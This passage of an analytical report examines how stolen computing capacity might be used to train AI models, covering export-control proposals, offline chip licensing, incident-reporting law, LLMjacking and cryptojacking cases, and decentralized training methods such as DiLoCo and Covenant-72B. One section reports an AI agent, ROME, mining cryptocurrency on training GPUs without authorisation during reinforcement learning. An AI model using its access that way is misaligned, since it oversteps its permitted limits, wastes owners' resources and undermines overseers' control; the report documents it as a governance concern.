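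The industry has disagreed about whether the signal option would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

The rules might not require anyone to report a failed check. A version that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June as a proposed amendment gives the Commerce Secretary a year to write a final rule. That rule "may include" a duty to tell BIS when the mechanism fails to confirm what it should, so the department would decide whether to require such reports.

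The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in December 2026. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that senators would add it to the annual defence bill along with two other measures on chip exports. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of such bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news summary, reports that the text includes the Act. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, expected a House vote as early as that week.

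The bill is about exports, so it would not cover a chip stolen and used in Texas. It could cover the Utrecht server if the university bought American chips after the requirement started, but the location check would keep confirming that the server was in the Netherlands.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which two senators introduced in April 2025, would pay whistleblowers for tips about violations of export controls. Its sponsors use "stealing" to mean smuggling. Techkoll does not list the bill among the chip measures in the December defence text. It might encourage a tip about stolen accelerators if the thieves also exported them illegally, but breaking into a server does not involve exporting chips.

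### How offline licensing works

Location verification gives the authorities information but leaves the chip running, whereas offline licensing lets a chip work only while it has a valid permit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design by Petrie in which many small security circuits on the chip each control part of its essential logic. To renew a permit, the chip could generate a random number, which its holder would send to the licensing authority. The authority would return a digitally signed permit tied to that number, so that nobody could reuse an old one. The chip would check the signature against a key that the manufacturer has fixed in its circuits, then credit itself with an allowance of computation. Each authorised operation would reduce the allowance, and at zero the circuits would stop the chip until it got a new permit.

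The chip does all the checking itself, so it does not need a permanent connection to the authority, which is what "offline" means here. Each security circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

This would be the strongest of these measures against chip theft. A thief could use the stolen accelerators until their current allowance ran out, but to renew it, someone would have to ask the authority for a permit for chips that the owner had reported stolen. Stolen accelerators would then be worth little to anyone who wanted to train with them, which might discourage theft.

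Offline licensing might also expose a hijack, although nobody designed it for that. Suppose the university's server is busy a tenth of the time and the department gets a permit for a year's computation at that rate. An intruder who kept all eight accelerators running would exhaust it in about five weeks. The department would have to ask for more and explain why, and might then discover the intruder. If the allowance were generous, or the permit limited time instead of operations, the department would notice nothing unusual.

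None of this exists on current chips. An H100 has counters for its operations, memory accesses and power use, but engineers built them for finding faults, and people can access them through the chip's software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes them as weak against a determined adversary. It cites estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a full system, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have it. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about retrofitting older chips, which they think could take one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were.

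Licensing also gives the authority great power over lawful owners. A hospital or university would lose the use of its own hardware if the authority refused or delayed a permit. Theft alone would hardly justify such a system, and the existing proposals are meant to limit training.

### Checks on cloud customers

Cloud accounts need separate treatment because the person who steals one never holds a chip. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify foreign customers' identities and report any who trained a large AI model that could assist cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule by the end of the Biden administration. Avellar and Grunewald note that the export rules did not directly cover cloud access as of July 2026. The Remote Access Security Act, which Congress was considering, would let BIS extend the rules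 to cloud access.

Providers do this kind of check mainly when a customer opens an account, so after a theft the provider's file still identifies the victim. The proposal grew partly out of a January 2021 executive order, which listed records such as the times a customer accesses an account and the internet addresses used. These records would help an investigator who already suspected theft, but the order did not require providers to look for it.

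Proposals to add up each customer's computation would record the thief's work but attribute it to the victim. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a plan by Egan and Heim in which providers count the hours of chip use and warn customers who reach set fractions of a legal threshold. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers report the total FLOP of their larger customers twice a year. Suppose a start-up runs eight H100s at 40% utilisation throughout a six-month reporting period, using 5 × 10^22 FLOP, and a thief runs a thousand more on its account for ten days, using 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The provider would report nearly eight times the start-up's real usage. The start-up would probably learn of the theft from its bill long before the report reached BIS. If it then disputed the charges, the provider would need to correct the report, and that correction could become the first official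 trace of the theft.

### The rules and the four forms of theft

The table below shows what each rule or device would record if it worked as intended. A dagger (†) marks an inference from how the rule or device works, which no source states.

| Instrument | Hijacked machine | Stolen cloud account | Stolen chip | Insider misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and the proposed Commerce reporting rule (lapsed) | No change to the owner's report† | No change to the provider's report† | Slightly lower capacity, if the cluster was large enough to report† | No change to the employer's report† |
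| Proposed cloud know-your-customer rule | Nothing, as nobody rents the machine† | The victim's identity, and perhaps a strange internet address† | Nothing† | Nothing, unless the insider works through a customer's account† |
| EU AI Act and SB 53 | Only what the thief reports† | Only what the thief reports† | Only what the thief reports† | Only what the insider or an informed employer reports† |
| Chip Security Act, with location checks | Chip in its usual place† | Chip in its usual place† | Nothing in transit; later, a move to another region or a missing answer† | Chip in its usual place† |
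| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Nothing† | Nothing† | Possibly a tip, if someone exports the chip illegally† | Nothing† |
| MIRI draft agreement, with its chip register | No change for a known cluster; a botnet could form an unregistered one† | No change† | A missing chip at the next update, if it belonged to a covered cluster† | No change† |
| Offline licensing | Allowance runs down early† | Provider's allowance runs down early, among many customers' jobs† | No new permit, so the chip stops† | Allowance runs down early, if someone other than the insider checks† |

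Almost every entry in the table is an inference because the rules were designed for other problems. Export controls address buyers who lie about where a chip is going, and compute thresholds address developers who might build something dangerous on hardware they control. The column for stolen chips has the most useful entries because stolen chips, like smuggled ones, end up somewhere they shouldn't be.

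A correct entry in the table can also be useless for an investigation. A location check that finds a stolen accelerator in another country would not show what anyone has computed on it. Offline licensing would show roughly how much computation an intruder had used, but not whether the intruder was training a language model, forecasting the weather or mining cryptocurrency.

### Would the victim have to report it?

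Most of these acts are already crimes. Taking a chip is ordinary theft. The main American statute covering hijacked machines is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. One of its fraud offences does not apply if the intruder obtained only the use of the computer and that use was worth no more than $5,000 in a year. At an assumed price of $3 per hour for each accelerator, an intruder using an eight-accelerator server would exceed that limit in about nine days. Other offences under the Act may apply sooner. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 makes unauthorised access an offence in itself.

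Insiders are harder to prosecute under America's Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who looked up a number plate for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. A cluster administrator who is entitled to start training jobs might have a similar defence. The employer could still dismiss or sue the administrator, and other laws on fraud or theft might apply.

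Criminal law does not generally oblige victims to report a crime. Incident-reporting rules require important organisations to report serious incidents. The EU's NIS2 directive, which member states had to put into national law by October 2024, covers sectors such as energy, health, banking and digital infrastructure. An organisation must send a first warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month. An incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others.

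Stolen computing capacity can meet this test, but it often won't. The EU has set a more exact threshold for cloud providers and data-centre operators. An incident can qualify by causing a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. At an assumed €3 per accelerator-hour, eight accelerators for a month are worth about €17,000, while a thousand accelerators for a week are worth just over €500,000. A large theft could therefore qualify on financial loss alone if the provider bears the loss. If the customer has to pay, the provider's loss may be small, and the customer may be a start-up too small for the directive to cover. The university in Utrecht may not be covered either, because NIS2 lets each member state decide whether to include educational institutions.

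The American equivalent is not yet in operation. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (SC Media, 2026) described delays to the final rule, including a missed legal deadline. The rule also missed the September target and was still waiting for White House review on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

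CIRCIA's definition of a substantial incident centres on lost data, disrupted operations and intrusions through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud company. An intruder who quietly uses spare capacity at night may cause none of these. Intruders have reason to avoid disruption because it prompts owners to investigate, so the thefts that last longest may be the least likely to trigger a duty to report.

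When a victim does report, neither law specifically requires them to say what the intruder computed. A final report under NIS2 describes the incident, its severity, its probable cause, the countermeasures and any cross-border effects. A CIRCIA report covers the affected systems, the weaknesses and techniques the intruder used, and the effect on operations. A careful victim might mention a training job in the description, but a report that described the activity only as "unauthorised processing on GPU servers" could still meet the legal requirements.

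CISA recently made its form more detailed, and according to Mascellino it now draws on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' techniques. The catalogue has an entry for hijacking a victim's computing resources, so CISA could in principle count such cases. But the entry applies whatever the stolen capacity is used for, so cryptocurrency mining and model training would both fall under it.

The security standards that companies follow voluntarily have a similar gap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used standards with the needs of data centres for frontier training, and found that the standards lack shared terms for security incidents specific to AI. It recommends a list of such incidents with a planned response to each. Its examples are the theft of model weights, the poisoning of saved versions of a model and the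 manipulation of training data, all of which harm a model the owner is building. The list would need a separate entry for someone training an unrelated model on the owner's machines.

Adding one question to incident forms, about what the intruder ran as far as the victim knows, would close part of this gap. Many victims couldn't answer, because they wipe and restore the machine as fast as possible. Some could, because a training job leaves large files of data and saved parameters on the disks. Without that question, outsiders depend mostly on the cases that victims, security companies and prosecutors decide to make public.

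## Incident reports on the uses of stolen capacity

In cases made public by victims and security companies, people who steal computing capacity mostly use it to mine cryptocurrency or run already trained AI models. Some intruders have controlled data-centre GPUs, and in at least one campaign they could also access a victim's models and training data. None of the incidents below includes a confirmed training run. But security companies notice some uses of a hijacked machine much more easily than others, so their reports are better evidence that a use occurs than that it doesn't.

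### Stolen access to language models

LLMjacking can run up a large bill in a few hours. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Google's incident-response company Mandiant, draws on several cases that Mandiant handled that year. The victims worked in finance, retail, technology and transport, in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that some incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day, and that at some the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off the intruders.

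*Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes a thief who used stolen access keys to make more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours. The victim owed nearly $1 million. That is at least 17 calls a second, at about $2 each. A short chatbot question costs far less than $2, so these were probably long requests, such as those software agents make when working through large files.

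The thief was supplying a service called Jet Night, which sells unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, and Google believes the service can make a profit only with stolen keys. Google calls such resellers "LLM Mixers" and has seen one group of criminals break in and another sell the access. Jet Night has told its customers about several outages, which probably happened because victims had found the theft and cancelled their keys.

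All of this is inference. At $3 an hour, the same $1 million would have rented about 330,000 H100-hours, about a third more than the estimate for fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B. But a key that gives access only to a model service can't be used to rent bare hardware.

Some intruders also seem to get hardware. Google lists "GPU hardware provisioning" among the ways they make money, which presumably means starting rented GPU machines at the victim's expense. A thief could train a model on such machines, but could equally use them for mining or for running models, and neither Markovic nor Muncaster describes a case of training.

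Victims often discover LLMjacking through its cost, and a consultant quoted in *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026) says they find out only when the bill arrives. There can be earlier signs. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in several of Mandiant's cases the victim had never switched on the AI services that the intruder used. Any activity on those services was therefore suspicious, and an automatic alert could have caught it before the charges built up.

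Researchers can learn more about what stolen answers are used for, which a bill does not show, by setting up decoy servers that look carelessly exposed and record what intruders ask them to do. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes decoy model servers that outsiders connected to software agents for attacking other computers. One operator had given the agent a live target, while another seemed to be testing the set-up without having used it yet. This evidence of use is unusually direct because the decoys log the requests themselves. But a decoy that offers only a model's answers would not attract someone looking for somewhere to train a model.

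### Mining on AI servers

Illicit mining, or cryptojacking, makes money without any customers. Miners earn currencies such as Monero by running huge numbers of trial calculations. Each machine can work independently, and a mining pool combines the attempts of many machines and shares out the coins. Mining needs no data and very little network capacity. Ordinary processors can mine Monero without a GPU.

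The group behind ShadowRay 2.0 hijacked the best hardware in the published cases. Ray is open-source software that spreads AI jobs, including training, over many machines. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) report that in November 2025 their company, Oligo Security, found intruders taking over Ray clusters around the world. The intruders were particularly looking for Nvidia A100s, the generation of accelerators before the H100. One hijacked cluster had more than 1,000 nodes and would have cost $3 million to $4 million a year to rent.

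Judging by the price, most of the cluster's thousand nodes were probably ordinary servers. At $4 million a year, the cluster cost about $460 an hour, or less than 50 cents per node. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the price of one A100 at $3 to $4 an hour. Even if the entire bill had been for A100s, the cluster could have held at most about 150 of them, which together have roughly the 16-bit speed of 50 H100s.

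The intruders mined cryptocurrency, stole passwords and other data, and used some machines to flood websites with traffic. On one server they could reach a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of source code, models and datasets. They therefore had accelerators, software for distributing a training job and a company's own training material, but they used the hardware mainly for mining. This is the best evidence in these cases that such intruders want quick money rather than a model. It is much weaker evidence about a group that wanted a model and couldn't buy the chips.

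The campaign may have started in September 2024, about 14 months before Oligo found it. On one cluster, the owner's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle while a miner was using them. Sastry and colleagues had suggested that monitoring compute use could reveal an intrusion, but that works only if the readings are accurate. The intruders usually left some capacity free, so the owners' jobs could continue. However, competing groups sometimes shut down legitimate work along with each other's miners. When the code-hosting site GitHub blocked the group's account on 17 November, the group had a new one within two hours.

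Oligo also counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet. The count includes decoys, and it includes servers whether or not intruders had taken them. Oligo sells protection against this kind of attack, so it has a commercial reason to publicize the number exposed rather than the smaller number taken.

PoeLLM is a larger botnet, but its hardware is less certain. *PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet* (Kapko, 2026) reports that it has compromised more than 3,400 servers since April 2026. Black Lotus Labs, the security research group of the network operator Lumen, found it in June while investigating something else and published its findings in October. *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (Markovic, 2026) adds that most of the servers are in the United States and Western Europe and that the operator seems to be motivated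 by money.

Most victims were running open-source AI software, chiefly LiteLLM and Ollama, but neither program requires an AI accelerator. LiteLLM passes requests to models that may run elsewhere, and Ollama can run models on a server with only an ordinary processor. Hundreds of the other victims were running a PDF converter or a tool for storing code. The published count is of servers, and working out how many GPUs the operator gained would require knowing what hardware those servers contained.

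The researchers recognised the mining partly from where the servers connected. The main thing the first 900 victims had in common was contact with a Russian mining service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*. Ryan English of Black Lotus Labs told Kapko that investigation continues into what the operator has achieved beyond mining and searching for new victims. The malware also lets the operator run other programs on the servers, so their use could change.

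The ComfyUI campaign of spring 2026 targeted machines that more often have a GPU, because people usually run ComfyUI, an image-generation program, on a computer with a graphics card. heise's *ComfyUI servers* dates the attacks from 12 March. The Hacker News reports that the intruders mined Monero and Conflux, which is mined with graphics cards, and probably also sold other criminals the ability to route traffic through the machines. They also changed the settings of a rival group's miners to send the earnings to themselves.

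The security company Censys found this campaign because the intruders had left a folder of their tools open on the internet. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* counts more than 1,000 ComfyUI servers that anyone could reach, but the number infected is unknown.

### Large botnets with little useful hardware

Some of the biggest botnets would be almost useless for training. Raptor Train, which Black Lotus Labs described in September 2024, took over more than 200,000 routers, cameras and storage devices over about four years. Roughly 60,000 of them were active at its peak in 2023. The FBI linked the botnet to a Chinese company and removed the malware from infected devices under a court order.

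A home router typically has less than a gigabyte of memory and no accelerator. A small language model with a billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up two gigabytes before training begins. People who run botnets like Raptor Train want the devices' internet connections, which let them search for weaknesses in other networks while appearing to be ordinary households.

This makes one story from June 2026 implausible. The website WebProNews reported that a botnet was training AI models, citing an article in the technology publication The Register. That article, *Chinese agents caught rebuilding botnets* (Lyons, 2026), describes the revival of JDY, a botnet of more than 1,500 routers and other connected devices. Black Lotus Labs, which links the botnet's operators to the Chinese state, found that they were scanning for vulnerable systems, most prominently those of the US military.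 Lyons does not say that the botnet was training AI models.

Lyons's article does mention AI, in a separate part about people in China who used ChatGPT to write social-media posts against American data centres. WebProNews may have mixed up the two subjects, although that is a guess. Either way, the source it cites does not support the claim, so the case should not count as an example of training on hijacked machines.

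The number of machines was just as misleading in November 2026, when intruders reportedly redirected about 64,000 Bitcoin miners to a mining pool called OCEAN. Smith (2026), in *64,000 Bitcoin Miners Redirected to OCEAN, but No Block Found*, connects the incident to weaknesses in the central management of such machines. A Bitcoin miner's chips can perform only Bitcoin's own calculation, so the 64,000 machines could not train an AI model of any size. The intruders also earned no Bitcoin reward, because the network pays one only for finding a block and they found none. Luxor, a mining technology company, says it contained the incident, but the full scale is still unclear.

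| Case | Machines | Hardware | Possible value for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowRay 2.0 | More than 1,000 in one cluster | Servers, some with A100s | Real, but limited by the number of A100s |
| PoeLLM | More than 3,400 | Servers, mostly running AI software | Depends on an unknown number of GPUs |
| ComfyUI campaign | Unknown | Computers for generating images, usually with a graphics card | Depends on an unknown number of GPUs |
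| Raptor Train | More than 200,000 over four years | Routers, cameras and storage devices | Almost none |
| JDY | More than 1,500 | Routers and other connected devices | Almost none |
| OCEAN incident | About 64,000 | Single-purpose Bitcoin miners | None |

Some of the counts are also running totals, so they don't measure how many machines were available at the same time, which is what a training job needs. Raptor Train's 200,000 covers several years, and the operators had lost many of those devices by the end. PoeLLM's 3,400 covers everything compromised since April.

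### An advertised AI botnet and a possible attempt at training

In July 2026 the security company Flare published *Mycelium Framework* (Morag, 2026), which describes an underground advertisement for something closer to a botnet for AI. The advertised software would sort hijacked machines by their processors, GPUs, installed AI models and stolen access keys, then send each one suitable work. For example, a machine with access to a leading commercial model might get the most demanding writing tasks, and one with a small local model might produce spam in bulk. The seller also offers password cracking and searches for vulnerable systems.

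Morag calls this the first advertisement Flare has seen that presents a botnet as an AI service. But the seller supplied no code and no proof that the software works, and Flare found no other trace of it. Morag thinks parts of the 1,700-word post look wildly exaggerated and that an AI probably helped write it. The advertisement is still worth taking seriously because criminals have already used nearly every component separately. The product is therefore possible to build, but that is much weaker than evidence that someone has built it. Flare sells monitoring of the forums where such advertisements appear.

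Even if every claim in the advertisement were true, Mycelium would not be a training network. The advertised AI work is mainly inference, where each request can go to a different machine and be handled independently. Password cracking can also be split this way, with each machine trying its own list of guesses. Machines that train one model together have to keep exchanging updates, and this is not among the advertised services.

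Sysdig, another cloud security company, published a case in early 2026 that comes closer. In November 2025 an intruder took over an organisation's Amazon cloud account, used it to query language models and started an expensive GPU server. The server's setup script installed software for training models, and Sysdig thought training was a possible purpose, but it did not report that the intruder had trained anything. The same kind of software is useful for other work on GPUs, so the script is at most evidence of preparation.

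### Stolen chips and insider misuse

Physical theft is easy to recognise, but the victim rarely learns what happens to the chips. In October 2021 thieves stole a shipment of gaming graphics cards from a lorry in California. The owner, the manufacturer EVGA, said it would not register the stolen cards or honour their warranties, though a card still works without a warranty. It also told buyers how to check a serial number. This was in effect a small private chip registry, and like other chip registries it could not show what anyone was using a card for.

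The cards were gaming cards from Nvidia's RTX 30 series, which people can also use to train small models. A thief who only wants money can sell such cards to almost anyone, whereas the buyer of a crate of H100s needs servers, cooling and a lot of power.

Insiders have misused research computers much as outside intruders do. The inspector general of the US National Science Foundation reported in 2014 that a researcher had mined bitcoin on supercomputers at two universities. The mining used more than $150,000 of computing time and produced bitcoin worth $8,000 to $10,000. The researcher said it was a test of the machines, but neither university had authorised one. Both universities cut off the researcher's access, and the government suspended the researcher from federal funding.

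People keep mining on stolen capacity even when it is very inefficient because they don't pay for the computing. The researcher used at least $15 of computing for every dollar of bitcoin. The same reasoning would apply to training. Someone with free access to a cluster might accept slow or wasteful methods that no paying developer would consider, so showing that a training run would be uneconomic does not rule out a thief attempting it.

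### An AI agent that diverted GPUs

AI systems can also divert capacity without being asked. The technical report *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a case involving ROME, a model that researchers affiliated with Alibaba trained to carry out tasks by writing and running code. During reinforcement learning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall repeatedly raised alarms about the training servers. Some of the traffic resembled cryptocurrency mining.

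The researchers first treated the alarms as an ordinary security incident. They then compared the times with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with actions by the agent, ROME. It had mined cryptocurrency on GPUs assigned to its training, although its tasks did not call for mining. The researchers regarded this as a side effect of reinforcement learning.

This incident most closely resembles insider misuse. The agent had permission to run programs on the servers and used it for a purpose the owner had not approved. As with a human insider, neither a registry nor a location check would have recorded anything unusual. The firewall detected the mining because mining produces recognisable traffic, and the researchers could trace it to the agent because they had kept detailed records of what the agent did. An agent that used the spare GPUs for a computation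 inside the same cluster might not have triggered a firewall alarm.

The evidence comes from the developer's own records of one training project, so it can't show how often agents do this. But it does mean an investigator who finds an unexplained job on a cluster can no longer assume a person started it.

### Why silence about training is weak evidence

Security companies detect intrusions in different ways. Lumen carries internet traffic and can see which servers contact a mining service. Censys scans for machines exposed to the internet. Mandiant examines the systems of organisations that hire it, often after they receive an alarming bill. These methods are good at finding the kinds of misuse described above, but none routinely shows what a hijacked GPU is calculating.

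Mining is especially easy to recognise because the software is well known and the machines usually connect to a pool whose address researchers can look up. LLMjacking is conspicuous because the victim is billed. A training job on a hijacked university server would produce neither clue. It would use electricity and keep the GPUs busy, but so would the university's legitimate research. If the owner found the intruder and wiped the disks without looking closely, the case might be recorded as just another intrusion.

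Commercial interests also affect what companies publish, though not in an obvious direction. Firms that sell protection have reason to make a threat sound large. Tredger, for instance, reports that the security company ESET warned that South African banks and telecoms firms are now primary targets of LLMjacking, but admitted that there is little data for the country. But a company that found a real botnet training AI models would also have good reason to announce it. Flare published a long analysis of Mycelium based on one unproven advertisement. The lack of confirmed cases therefore probably means that such training is rare or that nobody has recognised it, rather than that companies know about many cases and are keeping quiet.

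The more likely someone is to identify a case of training on stolen capacity and make it public, the more the absence of reports counts as evidence against the practice. Suppose the chance is 10% per case, a figure used only for illustration because no one has measured the real one. A single case would then stay unknown nine times out of ten, so the absence of a report would be very weak evidence that it had not happened. With 20 independent cases, the chance that all of them stayed unknown would be 0.9^20, or about 12%. The absence of reports is therefore some evidence against a widespread practice, but hardly any against one or two careful operations.

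Nearly all the intruders in these reports wanted money, and mining cryptocurrency or reselling access pays sooner than training a model would. Compute monitoring is partly a response to actors with other motives, such as a developer trying to exceed a legal limit or a government that can't import enough chips. These actors would have a reason to train models and a strong reason to stay hidden. They would probably try to be less conspicuous than the criminals in the reports, so the habits of cryptocurrency miners are a poor guide to what they would do with the same machines.

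## Training runs on pooled hardware

Several groups have openly trained language models on machines that have many different owners and are connected over the internet. Unlike the victims in the incident reports, these owners agreed to take part. The largest such run appears to be Covenant-72B, which used data-centre accelerators and took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a twentieth of the EU's 10^25 threshold. Runs on consumer graphics cards have been much smaller. These projects raise the questions of who is legally responsible for a shared model and how a pool could recognise a hijacked machine.

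### Why training is harder to share than other calculations

People have pooled home computers for decades. SETI@home, which the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 1999, cut recordings from a radio telescope into small pieces and sent them to volunteers' computers. Each computer searched its piece for unusual signals and returned a short result. The computers never had to contact each other, and if a volunteer switched theirs off, the project could send the same piece to someone else.

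Folding@home uses the same approach to simulate how proteins move. At its peak in 2020, it performed 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 leading supercomputers combined, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). In *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), Kryś, Sharma and Egan count about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million ordinary processors at the peak. They warn against treating the total as AI training capacity, because the work is so different.

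Each training step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced. Machines usually share the work through data parallelism, in which each machine holds a copy of the model and processes different examples. After each step, the machines average their corrections to keep the copies identical. Epoch AI calculates that for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, one such exchange over a typical home connection would take about eight days. The model needed about 235,000 steps, so training would take about 5,000 years at that rate.

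Home computers also join and leave during a training run. In a conventional run, one failed chip can hold up all the others. Even in a purpose-built data centre, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026, *Agora*). Volunteers who turn off their computers at night would cause many more.

### Exchanging updates less often

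Low-communication training deals with the slow connections by letting the copies drift apart for a while. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, at Google DeepMind, developed the method on which several of the later runs build. One round goes as follows:

1. Every participant starts with the same parameters.
2. Each participant trains its own copy on its own share of the data for many steps, without contacting the others.
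3. Each participant works out how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round.
4. The participants average these changes and use the result to update the shared model.
5. Everyone receives the updated model, and the next round begins.

If θ stands for the shared parameters at the start of the round, and θ_i for participant i's parameters at the end, the average change among k participants is:

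Δ = (1/k) × [(θ − θ_1) + (θ − θ_2) + … + (θ − θ_k)]

The software then moves θ in the direction opposite to Δ, since Δ is the old value minus the new one. It also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which worked better in the experiments than applying the plain average.

Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on a model of 150 million parameters, with eight participants exchanging updates every 500 steps. It reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower means the model predicts text better), compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism using the same compute and data, and it communicated 500 times less. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps made perplexity only 2.9% worse than exchanging them every 50.

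These were small models, with at most 400 million parameters, and later results are less favourable. Epoch AI cites a study in which going from one participant to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If that trend continued, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model. Nobody has tested the trend at that scale. With such a penalty, a pooled model could cross a compute threshold, measured in FLOP, while being less capable than a centrally trained model just below it.

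### How much data a 72-billion-parameter model sends

Exchanging updates less often is not enough for a large model, because each update is still very large. At 32 bits (four bytes) per parameter, an update to 72 billion parameters takes up 288 gigabytes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) assumes an upload speed of 110 megabits per second, at which sending it would take almost six hours. Participants computed for 20 minutes per round, completing 30 steps. If they had exchanged full updates after every step, each 40 seconds of computing would have required almost six hours of uploading.

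They therefore compressed the updates as well, using a method called SparseLoCo. It divides most of the model's parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each of those changes takes 14 bits, 12 for its position in the block and two for a rough value:

full block = 4,096 × 32 bits = 131,072 bits

compressed block = 64 × 14 bits = 896 bits

The compressed block is about 146 times smaller, which reduces the whole update from 288 gigabytes to about two. Each participant's software stores the changes it leaves out and adds most of their value to the next round's changes, so a small correction that keeps recurring eventually becomes large enough to send. Exchanging updates every 30 steps instead of every step reduces the data sent by another factor of 30, for a total reduction of about 4,400 times.

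Uploading two gigabytes every 20 minutes or so requires an average of 13 megabits per second, which many home connections can provide. But each participant also has to download everyone else's update. With 20 participants, that is about 37 gigabytes per round, which take ten minutes to download at the 500 megabits per second the paper assumes.

Lidin and colleagues report that exchanging updates paused computing for an average of 70 seconds per round. At the connection speeds they state, uploading a single update would take more than two minutes, so either the real connections were faster or part of the transfer happened outside the pause they measured.

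For this method, an ordinary home computer's memory is a bigger obstacle than its internet connection, because every participant has to hold a complete copy of the model. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of Covenant-72B take up 144 gigabytes, and training needs more memory on top of that. An RTX 4090 gaming card has 24 gigabytes.

### Dividing the model instead of copying it

Agora, a system from Pluralis Research, avoids the memory problem by splitting the model into consecutive groups of layers, called stages. Each contributor's machine holds one stage. Coordinating programs pass a piece of text through the stages in order, relaying each machine's intermediate results to the next, and then pass the corrections through in reverse. The software compresses this traffic about a hundredfold.

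Several machines hold copies of each stage. If one goes offline, the coordinating program sends the next piece of text to another. The copies diverge, as in DiLoCo, so every 20 steps the machines in a stage average 5% of their parameters while continuing to train.

Avraham and colleagues argue that slow connections would matter less for larger models. Doubling a model's width doubles the data that passes between stages but quadruples the computation within each stage, so machines spend relatively less time communicating. This trend has a limit, because a model that needs more stages also needs more relays between machines. The largest run they report had 8.6 billion parameters.

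Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pretraining because much of the work consists of a model attempting problems, which separate machines can do independently. These machines still need regular copies of the updated model, but they can work with a version that is a few steps out of date. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 project, more than 800 machines helped generate attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model while other machines updated it. Generating the attempts took four times as much compute as the updates, according to Epoch AI. This division of labour is much closer to Folding@home than pretraining is. Since post-training takes a growing share of the compute for some models, reinforcement learning may become the more important use of scattered hardware.

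### The main public runs

Early volunteer projects were small. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes one in which volunteers used consumer hardware to complete a training run in 22 days. The same run would have taken more than three months on a server with eight V100s, an older data-centre accelerator.

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 was much larger. In 2024 up to 14 participants, each with eight H100s, trained a model of 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Nous Research followed with Consilience 40B in 2025 and, in *The Next Phase of Psyche*, called it the largest distributed pretraining run so far. Both projects chose their participants in advance.

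Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant-72B training run. It started on 12 September 2025, according to Templar's *Checkpoint One*, and Covenant AI, the company behind it, announced the finished model in March 2026. Participants were expected to bring at least eight B200s, the generation of Nvidia accelerators after the H100. The software accepted updates from at most 20 participants per round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. By the usual rule of thumb, the run used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP (6 × 72 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion tokens).

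Two projects from 2026 have larger headline numbers but did much less training. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes the pretraining of a 100-billion-parameter model as the largest distributed pretraining run over the open internet, but the run lasted about two days and covered 1.1 billion tokens. Covenant-72B took around 700 times as much compute. Agora's public run, Pluralis-8B, ran for 40 days on 330 contributor machines, mostly with consumer GPUs. Nineteen H100s at 40% utilisation could have done the same computation in that time, and the eight in the Utrecht basement would have needed about three months.

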